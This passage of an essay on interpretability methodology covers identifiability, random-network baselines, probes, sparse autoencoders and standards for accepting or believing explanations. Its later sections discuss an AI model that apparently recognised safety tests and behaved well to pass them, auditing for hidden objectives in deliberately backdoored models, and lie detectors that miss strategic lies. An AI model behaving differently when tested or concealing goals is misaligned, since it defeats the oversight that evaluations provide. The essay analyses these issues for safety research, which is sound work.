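| Circuit | Expected error, output question only | Expected error, all five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither copy | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| c1 only | 0 | 0.2 |
| c2 only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both copies | 0 | 0 |

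With the extra questions, only the circuit with both copies is perfect. Preferring small circuits would have wrongly excluded it and left the other two tied. More generally, if at least one admissible explanation is perfect, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but not increase it.

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

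- *Estimation error.* The result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researchers tested many hypotheses without correcting for it.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best admissible explanation fits the network badly, as it would if the network did not store information linearly and researchers admitted only linear features.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
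- *Mismatch between measurement and claim.* Researchers measure one thing and claim another, for instance when they can read a concept from the activations and report that the network computes it.

Heap's result looks mainly like a mismatch of this last kind, because a high score shows that a description predicts a feature's activity, but not that training produced the feature. More data would correct an estimation error, but researchers still couldn't tell c1 from c2 if they kept asking only about the output.

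Non-identifiability has two sources. In *underspecification*, the admissible explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the same data, and the remedy is to admit fewer. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behaviour, as with c1 and c2. Researchers can address this with more discriminating tests, usually interventions. For example, they have found that removing a seemingly important component from a language model can make little difference because other components compensate, which they call the "hydra effect".

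The paper associates underspecification mostly with methods that predict and overdetermination mostly with methods that intervene, but the division isn't strict. Sutter and colleagues intervened throughout, and their problem was that their maps could fit almost anything. The natural remedy is to restrict the maps. Accounts A and B don't fit either category well. The network isn't overdetermined, because it has one set of connections and no spare mechanism. Admitting fewer explanations would leave a single account, but only because the researcher had excluded the other by stipulation.

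The framework does not stop a researcher from choosing the questions and the admissible explanations so that the one she prefers wins. *Dead Salmons* requires only that she report the choice, so that readers can recognise it as an assumption and not a finding. This safeguard is modest but useful, since researchers already make such choices whenever they pick a method.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

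To guard against dead salmon, *Dead Salmons* recommends running the same method on networks with random weights. If the random networks score as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence that training produced a mechanism. The probability of getting such a high score by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

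With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this with *probes*, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT, an older language model. In every layer, the probes did far better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A researcher who had compared the probes only with guessing would have reported that BERT represents sentiment in every layer.

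When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of BERT clearly beat the random networks. This comparison shows how much the trained layers add. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word and remains after they pass through random layers.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers used a Pythia model and kept its word representations while randomising the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. This supported the claim that the model learns something about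 geography beyond its word representations, although the learned part was much smaller than a comparison with guessing suggested.

This kind of test would also have caught the complex maps. If every random model matches the algorithm in 100 per cent of cases, no trained model can score higher, so p is 1.

But more than one explanation can pass the test. An account with c1 alone and an account with c2 alone could both beat every random network, and so could Accounts A and B. *Dead Salmons* itself calls correcting dead salmon a low bar. Researchers can use random networks to show that there is a mechanism to find, but they still have to ask how many descriptions of it pass the test.

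### What to believe when several explanations survive

If several explanations survive, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them, not just the one the method happened to produce. In the example with two copies, a researcher who has looked only at outputs should report that either copy would be enough and that she does not know whether the model relies on one or both.

If two explanations conflict and her evidence supports them equally, neither can be more than 50 per cent likely, and the limit falls as the number of rivals grows. She then has no warrant to believe any one of them. If the 45,543 explanations in Méloux's first network all conflicted with one another and had equal support, each would have a probability of about 0.002 per cent. But some of them are probably the same explanation under different labels, and duplicates do not lower each other's probability, so she should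 not simply count the explanations that survive testing.

She may believe what all the surviving accounts have in common. If Accounts A and B are tied, Dellsén's rule also allows her to accept only that common part as an explanation. She can still calculate with Account A, because Account B would give the same outputs, but she should treat "count" as convenient notation and not as a premise about what the network computes.

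Relying on one surviving explanation is riskier when the survivors make different predictions. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the two-copy model from outputting 1. He finds that the circuit with c1 alone reproduces every output, so he removes c1. The model's outputs don't change, because c2 is still there. Before removing c1, he needed to know that the circuit with c2 alone had passed the same test.

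*Dead Salmons* does not require realists to give up their position. A realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and the question of identifiability is whether such evidence is available. She can appeal to simplicity or other explanatory virtues, which the framework treats as limits on the admissible explanations or as initial preferences among them. But these do not always help. For example, no even-handed preference can break the tie between the circuit with c1 and the circuit with c2.

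A realist can reasonably reply that the tie arose only because the researcher asked a single question. Once she intervened on the copies, only one explanation remained, and anybody could have seen it from the wiring. The example therefore shows that the test was too weak, not that the network lacks a definite mechanism. *Dead Salmons* grants that interventions identified the right explanation here but points out that researchers knew in advance which ones to try. In a large network, different spare mechanisms may operate in different contexts, and nobody has solved the problem of finding interventions that distinguish them.

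The realist can also use part of the framework. *Dead Salmons* holds that no explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but it also says that finding the best explanation is an objective matter once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error. That may be nearly all a moderate realist wants. She can believe that the two-copy model has two copies, each sufficient on its own, because she has asked the relevant questions and only one answer is left.

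Her position is more difficult with Accounts A and B. Nothing in the network makes them interchangeable in the way that c1 and c2 are, so she could prefer one without being arbitrary in the same sense. For example, she might prefer explanations in which every quantity has its own unit. But she would then need a reason to think that networks store quantities this way, and she could not get it from this network, because the interventions give the same results either way.

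## What evidence licenses acceptance and what licenses belief

Accounts A and B are an extreme case because the evidence supports them equally. Researchers usually have some evidence that favours their explanation, and they need to know how much they can claim from it. Someone who can predict refusals from a language model's activations has learned less than someone who can cause refusals by changing those activations, and neither yet knows how the model computes whether to refuse.

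### Associations, interventions and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues grade claims about networks using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. An *associational* claim is that two things go together. An *interventional* claim is that changing one changes the other. A *counterfactual* claim is that, on a single occasion, one thing would have been different if the other had been. Evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not by itself establish a stronger one.

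They illustrate the grades with refusal:

- *Association.* A researcher trains a probe that predicts refusals from one layer's activations. She may say only that refusal is decodable from this layer, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both this layer and the refusals.
- *Intervention.* She replaces the layer's activations with values of her own, and the model refuses more often. She may say that intervening here changes refusals under the conditions she tested. She may not say that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).
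- *Counterfactual.* She takes one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Her answer holds for that run and need not hold for any other.

Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A researcher can run a network again on the same prompt, with the same random numbers, and change one activation. Doctors have no equivalent test, because they cannot repeat the same day with the same patient and a different drug.

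The pessimism is more reasonable for claims about what researchers infer from activations. To find out what the model would have done if it had not classified a request as harmful, a researcher has to decide which activations make up that classification and which to hold fixed. Two researchers can reasonably decide differently, as the defenders of Accounts A and B did when they switched off h2 in the exclusive-or network.

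Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods can establish. They graded 186 claims from 50 papers, and the wording of about 54 per cent of the claims could suggest a stronger kind of claim than the method supports. In 12 per cent the wording was two grades too strong, for example when researchers had only trained a probe but wrote that the model "encodes" something.

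These figures are rough because a language model did the main grading, and seven language models grading the same claims agreed only moderately. The figure falls to 47 per cent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader might take the wording, not whether the findings are reliable.

### From readable information to a mechanism

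Hu and colleagues divide the path from a first observation to a mechanism into smaller steps drawn from the history of neuroscience. Before taking any of these steps, a researcher should ask how much her result depends on how she measured it. For example, when she swaps activations between inputs, the results can vary with how she alters the input and how she scores the output.

A researcher should treat her choice of unit of analysis as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists can still decode information about an animal's task after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. If they had looked only for selective neurons, they would have missed how widely the information was spread.

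Next she has to show that the network uses the information she can decode. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which scientists could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties they don't need for the task they were trained on.

After an intervention shows that a part matters, a researcher still has to find out what the part does. Hu and colleagues advise her to state the operation she thinks it performs and predict where its effects should and should not appear. Suppose she thinks h2 in the exclusive-or network signals that both inputs are on, while her colleague thinks it records whether x1 is on. If she is right, setting h2 to 0 should change the output only when both inputs are on. If he is right, it should also change the output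 when x1 alone is on. The output changes only when both inputs are on, so the test refutes his account.

Even when she knows what each part does, she may not know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon afterward, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. They concluded that either side can maintain the plan and that each can restore it in the other. They could not have learned this by silencing only one side.

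The last step is to check what stays the same across training runs and model sizes. Depending on the result, the researcher may need to go back and choose a different unit.

Hu and colleagues call information "represented" if it is decodable at all, whereas Joshi and colleagues give "the model represents refusal here" as an example of a claim that a probe does not establish. Saying that a model represents something is therefore a stronger claim in the second paper than in the first. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting what they changed and what happened.

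### A standard for acceptance and a standard for belief

Joshi and colleagues remark in an appendix that someone who agrees with van Fraassen could use a sparse autoencoder's features without claiming they are the model's real concepts. But neither they nor Hu and colleagues propose a test for when a researcher may accept an explanation and when she may believe it. The two standards below combine the researchers' grades with the philosophers' distinction, and none of these researchers or philosophers has proposed them in this form.

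- *Acceptance.* The explanation succeeds at the use the researcher intends for it, and does better than a simple baseline, meaning the cheapest method that could do the same job without the explanation.
- *Belief.* The explanation meets the standard for acceptance, and the researcher has also eliminated the serious rivals that would have produced the same success.

An explanation should be compared with a simple baseline because it can predict well without improving on that baseline. If an account of a model's refusals predicts 95 per cent of them, but a list of suspicious words predicts just as many, researchers have no reason yet to rely on the account for predicting refusals.

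She must choose a comparison that suits how the account will be used. A table of the four correct answers predicts the exclusive-or network's output perfectly, so Account A cannot predict it better. But the table doesn't show what happens if both inputs are on and she sets h2 to 0, while Account A correctly predicts 2. Someone who wants to explain how a network works should therefore test her account on interventions, because a record of outputs can't predict their results.

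This standard for acceptance differs from Dellsén's. He asks whether an account is more probable than its rivals, but an account can be more probable without being useful for any particular job. A true account can also fail the baseline test for one job and pass it for another. Dellsén could fairly object that a researcher who wants only to understand a network need not care whether her account makes a good refusal detector. That is consistent with the baseline test, because understanding is then her intended use and she should test the account on interventions.

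To believe an explanation, a researcher needs to rule out only the rivals that are reasonably probable and fit her results. If some of these rivals survive, she may still believe what they and the explanation have in common. She should also apply the standard for belief to each part of an explanation separately, since a long explanation can be improbable even when each of its claims is probable.

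| Result | Belief it supports | What she may accept, if it beats a simple baseline | Rivals to eliminate before believing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer | The layer contains information about refusals | The probe as a refusal detector | The model does not use this information |
| Changing the layer changes how often the model refuses | The layer affects refusals under the tested conditions | The change as a way to control refusals | The change works through a side effect |
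| Effects appear where one proposed role predicts them and its rivals do not | The part does roughly this job under those conditions | The role as a premise in explanations of refusals | Other parts do the same job, or the role varies with context |
| Combined interventions show how the parts depend on one another | The parts are organised in this way, at this level of detail | The whole account as a working explanation | Another account describes the same organisation equally well |

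### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of the acceptance standard because researchers had high hopes for them and then compared them with methods that take less compute. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall that they expected a classifier built from interpretable features to be more robust to inputs unlike its training data.

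In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some probes used the features of a sparse autoencoder, and others used the model's activations directly. When tested on a different kind of prompt, the autoencoder probes did worse than the others. Smith and colleagues concluded that ordinary linear probes work very well and take little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

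Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for settings where sparse autoencoders should have an advantage, such as when data are scarce, some labels are wrong or one class is much rarer than the other. Probes built on the autoencoders generally did worse than the baselines. Simple methods also did about as well as sparse autoencoders at finding spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, where the autoencoders had at first looked promising.

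*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how easily the researchers could have missed this. They wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, and they repeatedly got encouraging results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. With a weak baseline, they could have accepted the features for a job that a simpler method does equally well.

When linear probes outperform sparse autoencoders, the results count against using the autoencoders' features as detectors. They are only weak evidence about what the network contains, and they don't show that the features are unreal. A sparse autoencoder could identify a network's parts perfectly and still detect a concept less accurately than a linear probe, because the probe learns directly from labelled examples of what it has to detect.

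Better evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of the four leading kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders did much better on different artificial data. An autoencoder's success therefore depends on the data, and nobody knows which kind of artificial data is more like a language model. Until someone finds out, accurate reconstruction of a model's activations is a poor reason to believe in an autoencoder's features.

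Sparse autoencoders have a better record at suggesting hypotheses. Nanda and colleagues credit them with helping researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, that models sometimes plan ahead, and that one model had a hidden goal. A linear probe cannot replace them for this purpose, because a researcher has to know what she is looking for before she can train one. She can reasonably accept the features as a source of ideas, provided they suggest things she would have missed with easier methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning.

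All these results concern particular autoencoders on particular tasks. A better autoencoder could pass a test that earlier ones failed, and researchers could then accept its features for that task.

### Grading a claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, this happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them, not because it was perfectly aligned.

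The evidence for this came from steering experiments by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The team derived a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations, from two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector for evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

Nanda and colleagues' account makes several claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

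The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent when the team subtracted the vector. This is an interventional result, and there is little reason to doubt it for the tests they ran.

The vector may carry something like general caution as well as evaluation awareness, because the two prompts probably differed in other ways too. Subtracting it could also have damaged the model and caused the misbehavior that way. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe ruling out side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. The team could test these alternative explanations by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length, and by checking whether the steered model mentions being tested less often but performs as well as before on other tasks.

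The claim that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests depends on the previous claim, so belief has to wait for the same checks. But auditors can already accept it as a working premise, because steering the model revealed misbehaviour that they could read in the transcripts, while the simple baseline of running the tests on the unaltered model revealed none.

"The model deliberately chose ethical actions in order to pass" is a claim about the model's goals. The steering result fits this claim, but it would fit equally well if training had just made the model more careful in situations that resemble tests.

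The model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 8 per cent, and Nanda and colleagues do not claim that figure as the ordinary rate. It could be higher because steering only partly removed the problem, or lower if steering's side effects caused some of the misbehaviour.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough, and for this purpose it was, because auditors could see the result. If the account of the vector is wrong, auditors may spend time investigating misbehaviour that the steering caused, but they will not miss misbehaviour they would otherwise have found.

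### When nobody can check the result

Suppose the auditors now use an explanation of the model to conclude that it has no hidden objective. A model with a hidden objective might behave well until it had an opportunity to pursue that objective, so the auditors can't confirm their conclusion by watching how the model behaves and have to rely on the explanation itself.

It is also harder to support a claim that a model lacks a certain kind of mechanism than a claim that it has one. One convincing circuit is enough to show that the mechanism is present, but to show that it is absent, the auditors need to have searched everywhere it could be. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, and an objective could depend on that part. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that such gaps prevent very confident conclusions even if models cannot deliberately disguise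 their thoughts.

Auditors can test their methods on models deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues trained such a model, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. If auditors repeat this exercise with many models, they can estimate how often they succeed.

To see how much such a success rate would support, suppose that they find 90 per cent of planted objectives and never report one that isn't there. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden objective. They search it and find nothing. The probability that it has one anyway is

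(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 1.1 per cent.

The first 0.10 is the chance that the model has a hidden objective, and the second is the chance that they would miss it. But an objective that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than one that researchers planted. If the auditors would find only 30 per cent of these, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 7.2 per cent.

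They have then learned very little from the search, since they started at 10 per cent. They can measure their success with planted objectives but can only guess at their success with accidental ones. Their conclusion therefore depends on a belief about their method that nobody has yet been able to test.

Researchers therefore need different things from an explanation depending on how they use it. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that steering a model may require identifying only the right group of directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. Someone who claims that a model has no hidden objective needs a nearly complete explanation. She also needs justification for believing it, because she has no result that would still stand if the explanation were wrong.

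### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Nanda and colleagues call their approach *pragmatic interpretability*. Their team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made. It now starts from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests, and then chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards this goal. They recommend trying the simplest methods first and developing more complex ones only when those fail.

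They developed this approach partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Their scores improved, but they could not tell what the improvement meant because they did not know how much error was acceptable. They learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

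In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, giving his personal opinion, defends the older aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, which he calls *ambitious interpretability*. He gives two reasons to pursue it. First, researchers may be unable to distinguish hypotheses by observing behaviour, such as hypotheses about whether a model is scheming. Second, they will need knowledge that applies to future models, which will probably be very different from current ones. If they know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

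Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess at the rest, or use a debugger to look at everything directly. With the debugger, she often discovers that she had been making several wrong assumptions without noticing.

Ambitious research also has ways to measure progress, according to Gao. Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by replacing all activations outside it with their averages and checking whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models it had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao expects the techniques could be extended to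 existing models, but that is a guess.

Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised, which he takes as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress. These scores also mean that no existing explanation of a network comes close to his standard of full understanding.

The disagreement partly resembles the distinction between acceptance and belief. Nanda and colleagues want explanations that are good enough to use, while Gao wants explanations that researchers can trust when no other evidence is available. But Nanda and colleagues also allow proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the result of an intervention, and these can provide evidence for belief. And Gao's tests do not rule out every rival explanation. If a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, any other sufficient circuit must overlap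 with it, but researchers may still describe the same circuit in different ways, as with Accounts A and B.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues recognize this danger and describe a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal.

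This advice works if researchers can eventually observe the failure. If a detector misses lies, someone may catch a lie by other means and choose a better proxy. If a model has a hidden objective, the first observable failure could be the harm the auditors wanted to prevent. Gao's argument is strongest in this case, because researchers would have to judge the explanation by how well it fits the network rather than by its results.

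A commenter on Gao's post replied that full understanding is probably impossible because a model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. The commenter added that answering one question at a time would not be enough either, since a person would have to assume for each answer that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter found it unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if ambitious researchers settle for answers that are merely more robust.

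The commenter is right that the difference is then one of degree, but it still matters to an auditor. A method that would find 90 per cent of accidental objectives would leave some doubt, but much less than one that would find 30 per cent. No one has shown that either approach can find 90 per cent, so an explanation does not yet justify believing that a model has no hidden objective. Auditors may still use the explanation as one safeguard among several.

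### From the model to the world

A researcher may have eliminated every serious rival to her explanation of a network and justifiably believe it. Oh and Jin argue that even if her explanation is accurate and the network reliably predicts some part of the world, these facts alone don't show that the world works the way the network does.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources as their training images, but lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. Researchers found that the networks relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which. The positive and negative images had come from different places, which marked their X-rays differently. This explanation of the networks was accurate, even though the markers have nothing to do with the disease.

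Testing at new hospitals exposed this mistake, but it would not expose every one like it. Oh and Jin suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones everywhere anyone can test. A network that detects the position would then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease. To tell the two networks apart, researchers need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, and they have to know enough about the disease and the imaging to find or create such a case.

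Even a network that is right about every possible input may work differently from the thing it predicts. For example, a hallway light with two switches can be wired so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. The exclusive-or network predicts this light perfectly. Its hidden unit h1 adds up the inputs, which no part of the light's wiring does. Two wires run between the switches, and the light comes on when both switches connect to the same wire. An electrician who believed the light worked like the network could not predict what would happen if one of those wires broke.

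Oh and Jin put the general argument in terms of luck. A researcher's network might or might not share the phenomenon's structure, and in both cases the predictions would be perfect and the explanation accurate. If she believes that the phenomenon has the network's structure and she is right, she is right by luck, so she does not know it.

As it stands, this argument would also rule out diagnosing an illness from a positive medical test. A positive result is compatible with both health and sickness, yet it can justify a diagnosis if it is much more common among the sick. In the same way, accurate predictions could justify a belief about structure if most networks that predict so well shared the structure of what they predict. But the researcher would need evidence that most of them do, and she cannot get it by examining one network more closely. Oh and Jin's main conclusion still holds, because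 that evidence has to come from outside the network and its explanation.

One reply is that researchers could build known causes into a network's design, so that it has to share some of the phenomenon's structure. An accurate explanation of the network would then describe that structure correctly. But the researchers would not have learned about the structure from the network, because they used what they already knew to design it.

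A researcher can still learn something about the world in this way. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation of a reliable network can suggest how a phenomenon might work if the explanation fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or leads to a test. Hu and colleagues likewise treat a mechanism found in a network as a source of hypotheses, which scientists should test with new data or experiments on the phenomenon itself. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar feature in a network that predicts protein structures may therefore believe that the network uses it. To plan her next experiment, she may also accept that proteins have something corresponding to the feature, but she can believe this only if the experiment supports it.
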